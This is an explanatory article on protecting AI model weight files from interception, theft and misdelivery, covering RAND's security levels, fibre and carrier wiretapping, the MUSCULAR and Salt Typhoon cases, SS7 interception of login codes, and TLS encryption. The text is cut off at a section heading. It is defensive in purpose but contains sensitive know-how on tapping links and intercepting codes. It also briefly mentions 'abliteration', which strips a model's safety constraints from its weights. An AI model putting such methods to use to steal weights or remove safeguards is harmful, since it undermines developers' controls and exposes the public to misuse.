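# Protecting AI Model Files from Interception, Theft and Misdelivery in Transfer and Storage

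## What model files are, where they travel and who wants them

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. These files contain the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers learned in training that together encode its capabilities. Model weight security is the part of information security concerned with who can get a copy of those files. It covers the network connections the files travel over, the disks that store them, the servers that run them, and the drives that people mail or carry between buildings.

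The US research organisation RAND (2024) defined the grades of protection that have become the usual standard in this field. It singled out the weights because they hold the results of nearly all the expensive work that goes into a model. Its report cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and someone who copies the finished files pays none of that.

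### Weights and the files that hold them

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The basic operation in a layer is *y = Wx + b*, which multiplies the incoming list *x* by a table of weights *W* and adds another list *b* to give the output *y*. Both *W* and *b* count as weights here (engineers also call them parameters). A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights, and a large model has many such tables. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the model's output fits its training data.

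A typical model file begins with a short header that lists the name, dimensions and number format of each table of parameters, followed by the parameters themselves in order. Each parameter is a number that usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 1 trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes (TB). Developers split a model of that size across many files, and a thief who misses some of them usually cannot produce sensible text with the rest.

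RAND names only two other things that the holder of a complete set of weights needs. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the tables fit together. Many engineers know the architecture, it is small enough to memorize, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the separate problem of protecting such ideas.

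RAND's figure for computing power doesn't include the size of the machine needed. Holding 2 TB of weights in memory takes 25 processors with 80 GB each, and running the model takes more memory. That would deter a hobbyist, but a criminal group could rent the processors. It could also round the weights to half a byte each, which would lose some quality but reduce the number of processors to seven.

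Once someone copies a model's files, the developer can no longer rely on its safeguards. Request filters, usage logs and the staff who ban abusive accounts are part of the developer's own service and are not copied with the files. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but that training is stored in the weights, and whoever holds the weights can change them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes one such technique, "abliteration", which removes a model's safety constraints, and quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calling the safeguards of downloadable models "effectively meaningless". Cappos was talking about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but his point also applies to stolen copies because the files run the same way however they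 were obtained. The developer also has no way to recall a stolen copy.

### One model from training to disposal

During training, the software regularly saves all the weights to disk in a file called a checkpoint, so that a crash loses hours of work rather than weeks. A full training checkpoint is larger than the finished model because it also stores values that the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. With Adam, a widely used method, and the usual number formats, the total is about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for the trillion-parameter model. A thief needs only the weights and could leave most of that data behind. Late checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the final model, and some of them may predate the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. One training run can therefore leave dozens of files worth stealing.

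Some projects send the weights out of the building before training is finished. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes a prototype that three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, built together. Each laboratory has data that it cannot easily share with the others. They used federated learning, in which the data stay put and the model moves:

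1. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data.
2. At the end of each round, or epoch, software called NVFlare exchanges the updated weights between the sites.
3. The software averages the three sets of numbers into one model; in the plainest form, each new weight is *(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3*.
4. The merged weights go back to the laboratories, and the next round begins.

This training method requires the sites to exchange weights repeatedly. With three sites reporting to a separate central server, a trillion-parameter model would be sent as six complete copies in every round, three inbound and three outbound. The laboratories' executives signed a memorandum of understanding that covers both weight transfers and data handling. Sandia Lab News reports that research will continue into preventing the model from memorising or reproducing the data, which suggests that this problem is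 not yet solved. If a model does memorise data, someone who intercepts its weights may also obtain fragments of the protected data.

After training, a model's files are routinely copied. RAND lists five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. The public service alone needs many copies, because answering users' requests (inference) takes groups of servers in several regions, and each group must load the full set of weights. If the developer sells through a partner's cloud, the files must also reach the partner's data centres, and an on-premises customer may want them on a drive.

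Backups add copies that few people think about, because backup software runs on a schedule and copies model files along with everything else on the disk. The last stage is disposal. Deleting a file usually removes only the disk's record of where the data sit, so a retired drive that looks empty can still hold a model until someone overwrites or destroys it. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies" in its catalogue of attack routes and points out that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

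### How long a copy takes

Sending a model with *N* parameters of *b* bytes each over a line that carries *r* bits per second takes *8Nb / r* seconds, where the 8 converts bytes to bits. The 2 TB model is 16 trillion bits.

| Line | Speed | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone line with a dial-up modem | 56 kbit/s | about 9 years |
| Ordinary broadband | 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours |
| Fast office connection | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |
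| Link between data centres | 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds |

These are best-case figures, which assume that the whole line is free and there is no overhead. If a thief can first round the weights to half a byte each, every figure drops to a quarter of its value.

RAND assumed in 2024 that the size of frontier models, the most capable of their time, makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. How much size helps depends on the speed of the connection. Copying a trillion-parameter model of 2 TB takes about 44 hours at 100 Mbit/s, which leaves time for someone to notice, but less than three minutes at 100 Gbit/s. Size also gives little protection against a person with physical access, because 2 TB fits on one small drive. A courier who delivers that drive in a day matches a line running continuously at about 185 Mbit/s.

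### Tapping, theft and misdelivery

In tapping, an outsider copies a file as it travels between a sender and a recipient who are both entitled to have it. The file still arrives intact and on time, so neither has an obvious reason to look for a problem.

Theft is copying the weights without permission from a server that stores or runs them, or taking the drive that carries them. Security staff call it exfiltration when the copy leaves through the organisation's own systems. Exfiltration is harder to notice than a missing drive because the original stays in place, and the only trace may be a log entry.

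Misdelivery does not require an intruder. An authorised person sends the file to the wrong address, shares a link that more people can open than intended, or packs the wrong drive. A misdelivery can become a theft, as when a parcel is left at the wrong building and somebody there copies its contents. RAND's catalogue, which deals with adversaries, has an entry for eavesdropping and wiretaps and several for physical access, but none specifically for misdelivery. The closest is "incorrect configuration or security policy implementation".

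### Encryption, keys, hashes and signatures

Encryption turns a readable file, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. It uses a procedure that anyone may know and a secret number, the key, that only the right people should have. A common key length is 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different keys, far too many to try one after another. When a 2 TB model file is properly encrypted, the secret the developer has to guard shrinks to a 32-byte key, because a thief needs both the encrypted file and the key to get the model.

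The simplest encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so the sender has to get that key to the recipient. Public-key methods use a linked pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Only the private key can decrypt what others encrypt with the public key.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a different one. A recipient can check that a delivered model is the right file and arrived undamaged by recomputing its hash and comparing it with the one the developer published. An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the published hash, so the developer can add a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it. Hashes and signatures reveal a swapped or altered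 file, but they don't hide its contents or prevent copying.

Encryption depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement, the NSA and other US officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

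### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, money, skill and equipment behind them. It defines each security level (SL) by the class of attack that a system at that level should stop.

| Class | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers running untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups making an untargeted or low-priority attempt | SL2 |
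| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5 |

The definitions behind these examples are more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the one for OC2, which describes an operation comparable to a single person, broadly capable in information security, who spends several weeks and up to $10,000, with some equipment already in hand but no existing access to the target. The same paper criticizes the levels for having no probabilities attached. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attack, but never says how likely. It uses weaker wording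 for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations of the top class, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

RAND interviewed 32 experts: six from government national security, six from the information security industry, eight security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and the literature, it compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might get at the weights. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public. The experts then helped score each vector from 1 to 5 for each attacker class, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. Eight vectors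 scored 1 for the three lower classes and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so only companies worried about state attackers need to defend against them.

The scores describe single operations, so they understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

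Some of the scores are more reliable than others. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital break-ins and weaker attackers. Their answers varied widely on wiretaps, leaked signals, physical access and supply chains, which matter most for files in transit. They also disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the protections of SL3 would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore closer to informed proposals than to the rough professional consensus behind SL1 to SL3.

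RAND also admits that it combined several different things into a single scale. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) separates two of them, rating what an attacker already controls and what the attacker could buy. Its tiers of money are based on real cases, from a $75 stabbing to the $69 million sarin attack by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. The distinction is useful here because a rich organisation with no hackers on its staff looks weak if judged by its present equipment, yet it could pay for a break-in or bribe an employee.

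AI has changed what a small team can do. An earlier RAND study found that people working with AI gained no statistically significant advantage in offensive hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI systems had made offensive hacking capabilities much more widely available, even to non-experts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's own Claude models, describes attackers who work faster and across more targets with fewer resources. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic also concludes in the report that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. That seems too strong for model theft as a whole, because an AI agent can help a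 novice find a flaw in a server but does not supply a splice in a carrier's cable or a recruit inside the data centre. The 2024 classes are probably most out of date for digital intrusion, where an OC2 budget now buys more than it did.

These attackers would want the weights for different reasons. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines and configure them freely. A stolen closed model would offer the same freedom with more capability. For many criminals, though, a free open-weight model is good enough, so the incentive to steal depends on how far ahead the closed models are. That incentive could grow if more developers stop publishing weights, as Alibaba did with the latest version of its flagship Qwen model. A rival state has more to gain, since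 one stolen copy could erase a lead that took the owner years to build.

### What is known about actual thefts

Few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights are known, Alper reported for Reuters around 1 October 2026 in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a story about Representative Ro Khanna's letters to five AI companies. RAND had counted one case, arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, referring to Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

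Much of what the news calls model theft is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens this way since at least late 2024. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 attack vectors because the resulting model imitates the original. But distillation doesn't require a copy of the model file, so encrypting the file doesn't prevent it.

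Crime reports use the word "stolen" loosely too. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that searches the internet for exposed model servers and uses them to plan break-ins while the owner pays the bill. The security company Symantec, which caught the tool with a decoy server, calls this "LLMjacking". The attackers steal the use of a model but don't take its weights. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports a trade in access to leading models at discounts of up to 97 per cent. It also warns that models on companies' own servers will become targets. An intruder who controls such a server may well be able to copy the model too.

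A short list of known thefts is weak evidence that few have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, and RAND notes that most long-running intrusions go undetected for years. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, neither company has the level of security RAND thinks is needed to stop a leading intelligence agency's standard operations, and RAND's experts would not expect the public to learn of a successful one quickly.

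## How telephone lines, cables and carrier networks are tapped

A model file that leaves a building usually travels over equipment that neither the sender nor the recipient owns. Telecommunications companies, or carriers, operate the cable in the street, the exchange or router it leads to, and much of the fibre between cities. Someone could tap the signal at any point on that path.

Tapping an ordinary telephone line poses little threat to a large model file, because a 2 TB model would take about nine years to send at dial-up speed and nobody sends one that way. But a tap could capture the key to an encrypted model. A 32-byte key takes about five milliseconds to send over the same modem, and a careless employee could read it out in a phone call as 64 hexadecimal characters.

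Carriers lease data circuits to businesses, and those circuits often run through the same ducts and buildings as the telephone network. An intruder inside a phone company may therefore be close to lines that carry model files. Carriers also handle the calls and text messages of the developer's staff, which can include login codes. These codes give an attacker a way into accounts rather than a copy of the file.

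### Where a signal can be copied

| Place | Access needed | What the listener gets | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper pair | The wire itself, a street cabinet or a building's wiring cupboard | The calls or data on one line | A visible device, or a change in the line's electrical measurements |
| Optical fibre | The cable, or a joint or panel where fibres meet | Everything on that fibre | A short interruption, or a loss of light |
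| Submarine cable landing | The operator's help, a legal order or an intruder in the station | The traffic of many carriers at once | Very little, if the operator is cooperating |
| Exchange or router | Administrator rights, in person or remotely | Whatever traffic the administrator selects | Odd logins, changed settings, extra outgoing traffic |
| Lawful-intercept equipment | Control of the carrier's own interception system | The communications of chosen people, and the list of existing targets | An intercept with no matching court order |

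A copper pair carries a varying voltage, and a device connected to the two wires can pick it up while drawing almost no current, so the people on the line hear nothing unusual. Fast office network cables are also copper, but they are harder to tap this way because both ends transmit on the same wires at once, so a listener in the middle receives the two signals mixed together.

Fibre carries light, so a tap has to divert some of it. If the tap takes a fraction *f* of the light, the loss in decibels, the unit engineers use for signal strength, is *−10 log₁₀(1 − f)*. Taking half the light causes a loss of 3 dB, which an operator would see at once. Taking a tenth causes a loss of about 0.46 dB, and taking a hundredth causes a loss of 0.04 dB. An ordinary connector can lose a few tenths of a decibel, and readings drift with temperature and repairs, so monitoring can catch a tap that takes a lot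 of light but can't prove that a fibre is untapped. Operators can also locate a new loss with an instrument that sends a pulse down the fibre and times the reflections, but only if somebody kept the readings from when the fibre was installed.

Deep water protects a cable on the seabed, as does the high voltage that powers its amplifiers. A state with specialised vessels might still reach it, but the same signals are easier to reach in the landing station, a building on dry land. A customer who leases capacity on the cable can measure only its own circuit, where a copy made inside the station leaves no trace.

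Routers have a built-in function that duplicates traffic so engineers can diagnose faults, and an intruder with administrator rights can use it to copy a file in transit. If the copy leaves over the carrier's own network, a stolen 2 TB file adds 2 TB to the router's outgoing traffic. A carrier that compares the traffic entering and leaving a router might notice the increase. A fibre tap doesn't add this traffic because the diverted light leaves on a separate fibre.

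Carriers have lawful-intercept equipment because governments require it. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to be able to isolate a customer's communications and deliver them to investigators who have a court order. The equipment is designed to keep the target from noticing, so an intruder who takes control of it gets a ready-made tap. A foreign spy service could also learn from the target list which of its agents are under suspicion.

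### MUSCULAR: a tap on private links between data centres

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying entire data flows from the fibre links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. The report, which drew on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, called the project MUSCULAR. According to the version reprinted in The Tico Times as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), GCHQ sent everything into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA tools then unpacked the two companies' internal data formats, and filters discarded what the agency didn't want, such as Google's copies of public web pages. In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, the NSA sent 181,280,466 new records back to its headquarters, including the text, audio and video of messages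 and details of who had written to whom.

Google and Yahoo had guarded their data centres well but had not encrypted the traffic between them. An NSA sketch shows the point where the public internet meets Google's cloud, with a note that encryption is "added and removed here!" Past that point, the companies relied on the privacy of fibre they had bought or leased for their exclusive use. Exclusive use keeps other customers off a fibre, but it doesn't protect against someone with physical access to it or an employee of the carrier that maintains it.

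Nobody outside the agencies has established where the tap was. Barton Gellman, one of the Post's reporters, said in PBS's *NSA use spying laws to tap into Yahoo Google traffic* that he knew neither the place nor the exact method. His evidence of a tap was that the agencies had seen things that existed only inside the companies' clouds. Perlroth and Markoff (2013), in *Government may have penetrated Internet cable*, report that, according to people familiar with the two companies' systems, the spies most likely tapped cables owned by carriers. Suspicion fell in particular on Level 3, then the largest operator of long-distance internet lines, though Perlroth and Markoff say it is impossible to be certain.

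Google said it was unaware of the interception, and Yahoo said it had given no agency access to its data centres. If those statements are accurate, both companies learned of the tap from a newspaper, despite their very large security budgets. Google had been worried about the possibility, and its head of security engineering had announced a month earlier that the company was racing to encrypt the links. According to a later statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NSA intercepts links to Google Yahoo data centers*, the work covered "especially the links in the slide". By early December both companies had said they were encrypting traffic between data centres.

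The location also mattered legally. The German broadcaster DW noted that the interception took place outside the United States, where the NSA did not need the kind of court order required at home. The agency could presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner. In 2011 a US surveillance court had ruled that a similar but much smaller collection on American soil was illegal. A developer that copies its model to a data centre abroad may therefore lose some legal protection, even from its own government, once the file crosses the border.

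The published documents concern email and other user data. Nothing in them suggests that the agencies took model weights, and large language models of today's kind did not exist in 2013. But the arrangement would suit model theft well. Yahoo's network sometimes sent whole email archives from one site to another, much as an AI developer sends a finished model to each region that will run it. Three days of traffic on a full 100 Gbit/s link is about 3.2 million gigabytes, which fits on some 135 large hard drives. An eavesdropper with that much storage doesn't need to know about a transfer in advance, because the file would still be in the buffer a day or two later.

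### Salt Typhoon: intruders inside the carriers

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state. Its intrusions into American carriers became public in 2024. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the group breached at least nine large telephone and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The hackers took telephone audio and a large collection of call records, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

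The campaign turned out to be much wider, affecting more than 80 countries according to a 2025 FBI advisory cited in ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. The article also mentions a US Defense Department finding that the group had stayed inside state National Guard networks for almost a year. Its main story, from the Financial Times, is that the group probably reached the email accounts of congressional committee staff, though it remained unclear whether the hackers had fully accessed the messages.

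These accounts concern calls and call records, and none mentions model weights, but the intruders' access to carrier networks could matter for model files too. Lumen now runs the American network that once belonged to Level 3, the carrier suspected in the MUSCULAR affair, and sells long-distance data circuits to other companies. The press accounts don't establish whether Salt Typhoon controlled the systems it would have needed to copy traffic from such circuits. A developer that sends unencrypted weights over a leased circuit is trusting the carrier to have kept out intruders as capable as these.

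There is little public evidence on whether the carriers have removed the hackers. In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon would not give her documents supporting their claims that their networks were now secure. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports her account that the companies pointed to reviews by the security firm Mandiant, then blocked it from releasing them. Withholding a security review from the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees carriers is harder to justify than withholding it from the public, since publishing it can show attackers where to look.

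The rules have also become looser. After the intrusions, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, interpreted wiretapping law as requiring carriers to secure their networks. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, called that rule "neither lawful nor effective", and the FCC replaced it with voluntary agreements in late 2025. In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier federal crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This suggests the network's owner may have been involved, but doesn't prove it, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about its purpose.

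In November 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, published a report that predates the attacks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had commissioned it in 2022 and then withheld it for four years. The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks and concluded that attackers could compromise them from anywhere in the world. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks.

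His argument is weaker for Signaling System 7 (SS7), an old protocol that is one of the report's main subjects. Two former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon did not use SS7 to break into the carriers, and one of them said the group used it only for some early reconnaissance. Fixing SS7 alone would probably not have kept the hackers out. Broad mandatory standards might have, depending on what Congress would have required and how soon.

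### Intercepted calls and login codes

SS7, the system phone networks use to locate subscribers and route their calls and texts, is still a serious problem for telephone users. Its designers assumed a small group of carriers that trusted each other, so a network may accept another network's report that a phone has moved without checking it. An attacker with access to the signalling system can exploit that trust to divert someone else's messages. According to EPIC (2024), most of the world's public telephone calls rely on SS7, and phones on upgraded networks may fall back to it. EPIC also cited an estimate that nine out of ten texts could be intercepted, which measures how exposed the networks were rather than how often they were exploited.

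How often this happens is disputed. IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024) describes a filing to the FCC in which a CISA official named Briggs said that abuse of SS7 and its successor, Diameter, may include monitoring calls and texts and delivering spyware to phones. Briggs also said he had seen "reliable information" that US carriers had leased some of the addresses used to route such messages to foreign entities. CTIA, the carriers' lobbying group, replied that AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon reported detecting no such incidents in the period its filing covered. Both statements could be true, because a diverted text looks to the carrier like one sent to a travelling customer, and EPIC warned that victims may not know their messages are going to someone else.

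Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, said in a statement that the 2022 report was based on vulnerabilities dating back to the mid-1990s, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025). Old vulnerabilities are still a concern if they haven't been fixed, and EPIC says attackers are still exploiting these.

An attacker who can intercept text messages may be able to steal a developer's model files. The attacker first obtains an engineer's password, perhaps through a fake login page, and tries to sign in. The service texts a six-digit code to the engineer's phone, and the attacker intercepts it and uses it to sign in as the engineer. No weights have crossed the telephone network at that point, but if the engineer's account can read the model files, the attacker can download them from a server in the ordinary way.

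Developers can cheaply remove this route by using physical security keys or codes generated by an app on the phone, since neither sends anything through the carrier's text-message system. The route tends to remain open in account recovery, where a service that normally requires a security key will still text a code to somebody who claims to have lost it. RAND's catalogue of attack vectors has a separate entry for such neglected alternative ways to log in.

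Intercepted calls are useful to an attacker even when nobody reads out a password. Call records alone show who speaks to whom, when and for how long. From a few months of records, a spy service could work out which employees manage the storage systems and whom to approach with a bribe or a convincing fake message.

### RAND's evidence on eavesdropping

RAND lists taps on telephone lines, office network cables and the internet's long-distance lines in the same entry as hidden microphones, cameras and people who listen in on conversations. According to RAND, an eavesdropper could use a tap to capture the weights in transit, which would complete the attack, or to collect a password, a key or blackmail material as one step in a longer attack.

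RAND's two examples support only the second use. One is the laser microphone, which picks up speech from a distance. The Soviet Union used it at up to 1,600 feet as early as 1947, and the parts for a basic version now cost a few dollars. The other is a flaw in the video-calling program Zoom that let an attacker eavesdrop and run code on the victim's computer. Neither involves a tapped line, and a microphone can't collect a terabyte of numbers. MUSCULAR is much better evidence that an eavesdropper can take bulk data from a fibre, although it involved two of the world's best-equipped intelligence agencies.

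RAND's experts disagreed widely about wiretaps, as they did about other methods that fall outside digital security, that academics seldom study, or that few attackers use. An expert who has worked for an intelligence agency may know of cases that a company's security chief has never heard of, and may not be free to describe them. A middling average score should therefore give a developer little reassurance, and it is safer to assume that a capable state can read any long-distance link.

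### What an encrypted link still reveals

Encrypting the file or the link before the data reach the carrier makes the copied signal unreadable, though an eavesdropper may store it in the hope of decrypting it years later. The eavesdropper can still immediately see the sender's and recipient's internet addresses, which stay readable in each packet because routers need them. Encryption also doesn't hide the approximate size of a large file or the time of the transfer.

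An observer can use those facts to estimate a model's size and its developer's progress. If *V* bytes pass between two sites and each parameter takes *b* bytes, the model has roughly *V / b* parameters. A single 2 TB transfer suggests a trillion parameters at two bytes each, or two trillion at one byte. Bursts of 12 TB every few hours look like checkpoints from a training run, and when the bursts stop, the run has probably ended or failed. If the same 2 TB then goes to data centres on three continents within a day, a launch may be close.

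These are guesses, since a training dataset or a nightly backup can be just as large. But an observer can check them against public announcements and, over time, get better at telling the patterns apart. The list of addresses is probably the most valuable result for a thief, because it shows which sites hold copies, including a backup site or a partner's data centre with weaker security than the main one.

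Hiding who is communicating, when, and how much data they send is harder than hiding the content. An encrypted tunnel between two sites conceals which servers inside them are communicating, but the sites remain visible. To hide volume and timing, the sender can keep the link full by sending meaningless data whenever there is nothing else to send, so that an observer can't tell a model transfer from an idle period. This is practical on a dedicated fibre, where the capacity would otherwise sit unused. On a shared connection, the developer would have to pay for the filler, and most would reasonably spend the money on securing the servers at each end instead.

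## How encryption protects a transfer, and where the protection ends

Suppose a developer wants to copy a finished 2 TB model from one data centre to another over a carrier's fibre that someone may be tapping. The machine at the new site connects to the one that holds the file and requests a copy. Both machines use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web pages. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* sets out the current rules, which replaced the 2018 edition in 2026.

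### Agreeing on a key over a tapped line

The two machines need a secret key for this session, but anyone monitoring the connection can read their first messages. Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets them agree on one despite this, using a large prime *p* and a second number *g*, both public. In the steps below, "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*.

1. The receiving machine picks a random secret *a* and sends *A = gᵃ mod p*.
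2. The sending machine picks a random secret *b* and sends *B = gᵇ mod p*.
3. The receiver computes *Bᵃ mod p* and the sender computes *Aᵇ mod p*. Both get the same number, *gᵃᵇ mod p*.

If *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, the receiver sends 5³ mod 23 = 10, and the sender sends 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. The receiver then computes 17³ mod 23 and the sender computes 10⁷ mod 23, and both get 14.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17 and has to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. That takes seconds, because there are only 22 powers to try. With a prime of more than 600 digits, nobody has published a way to do it quickly enough to be useful on an ordinary computer. Most connections now use a variant called X25519, which replaces the powers with points on a curve and needs only 32-byte messages. The software then derives the session keys from the shared secret,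 with a separate key for each direction.

### Proving who is at each end

Diffie-Hellman alone doesn't stop an impostor. Someone who controls the line could run a separate exchange with each machine, pass the data between them and read it on the way. Each machine therefore needs a certificate, a file that ties its name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority that the other machine trusts. Each machine sends its certificate and signs a transcript of the whole exchange with the matching private key. An interceptor would have to replace *A* or *B*, so the two transcripts would differ and the signature check would fail.

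TLS 1.3 normally requires the server to prove its identity with a certificate but makes this optional for the client (the machine that connects). Websites rarely ask visitors for a certificate because people log in with passwords. In a model transfer, the client receives the weights, so the developer should require certificates from both machines (mutual authentication). Otherwise, anyone with a stolen password and network access to the server could request a copy.

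### Sending the file in 122 million blocks

TLS splits the file into records of at most 16,384 bytes, so a 2 TB file needs about 122 million of them. The sender encrypts each record with a method such as AES-GCM, producing ciphertext and a 16-byte tag. The tag depends on the key, the contents and the record's position in the sequence. The receiver checks every tag and closes the connection if one is wrong, so an attacker can't alter, repeat or reorder records without detection. The tags and headers add 22 bytes to a full record, or about 2.7 GB over the whole file.

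Rescorla puts the safe limit for one set of AES-GCM keys at about 24 million full-size records, so a sender who transfers the whole file over a single connection must change keys at least five times. The software computes each new secret from the last with a one-way function and should then delete the old one. A thief who captures the keys near the end of the transfer can't decrypt records sent under earlier keys, but can read everything sent afterward on that connection.

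An attacker could also cut the connection partway through and hope that the receiver accepts an incomplete file. TLS ends a connection with an encrypted closing message, and a receiver that doesn't get it can't assume that the file is complete. Comparing the file's hash with the developer's signed one is still worthwhile, because TLS only checks the data that the sending program gave it, so every tag would be correct even if a faulty disk had already damaged the file.

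After the transfer, both machines erase *a*, *b* and the session keys. This gives the connection forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals a certificate's private key next year can't use it to decrypt a recording made today, because that key only signed messages and never protected the session keys. The 2026 edition also forbids software from using the same *A* or *B* in more than one connection. This protection can still be lost. TLS lets two machines reconnect using a key they already share, and if they use that key alone, a thief who gets it can decrypt a recording of the new connection. Many programs also have a debugging option that writes session keys to a log file, where they can remain for years.

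### TLS, IPsec and MACsec

TLS encrypts the traffic between two programs. IPsec usually runs between gateways at the edges of two networks and encrypts everything that passes between the networks. MACsec encrypts the traffic on one physical link, such as the fibre between two switches.

| | TLS 1.3 | IPsec between gateways | MACsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a listener can still see | The two machines' internet addresses, and the size and timing of the traffic | The gateways' addresses, size and timing | The hardware addresses of devices on the network, size and timing |
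| Where decryption happens | In the program at each end, or in a proxy between them | At the gateway | At the device on the far end of each link |
| Who can read the file there | Whoever controls that machine | Whoever controls the gateway or can tap the network behind it | Whoever controls any switch on the route |

The last row matters most for model files. The network equipment maker Extreme Networks says MACsec works hop by hop, so a switch can inspect the traffic between one link and the next. If the route crosses a carrier's switches, the carrier can read the file at each of them. MACsec is better suited to a leased fibre with no carrier equipment that reads the traffic, because the developer then owns the device at each end.

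A developer can also combine the layers by running TLS between the two storage programs and sending that traffic through an IPsec tunnel. A listener then sees only traffic between the gateways, and a compromised gateway exposes only TLS ciphertext. If the budget allows only one layer, TLS between the programs is the best choice because it leaves the fewest machines holding plaintext. According to *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024), TLS also works inside the hardware-isolated areas of confidential computing, but IPsec does not.

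### What encryption costs in speed

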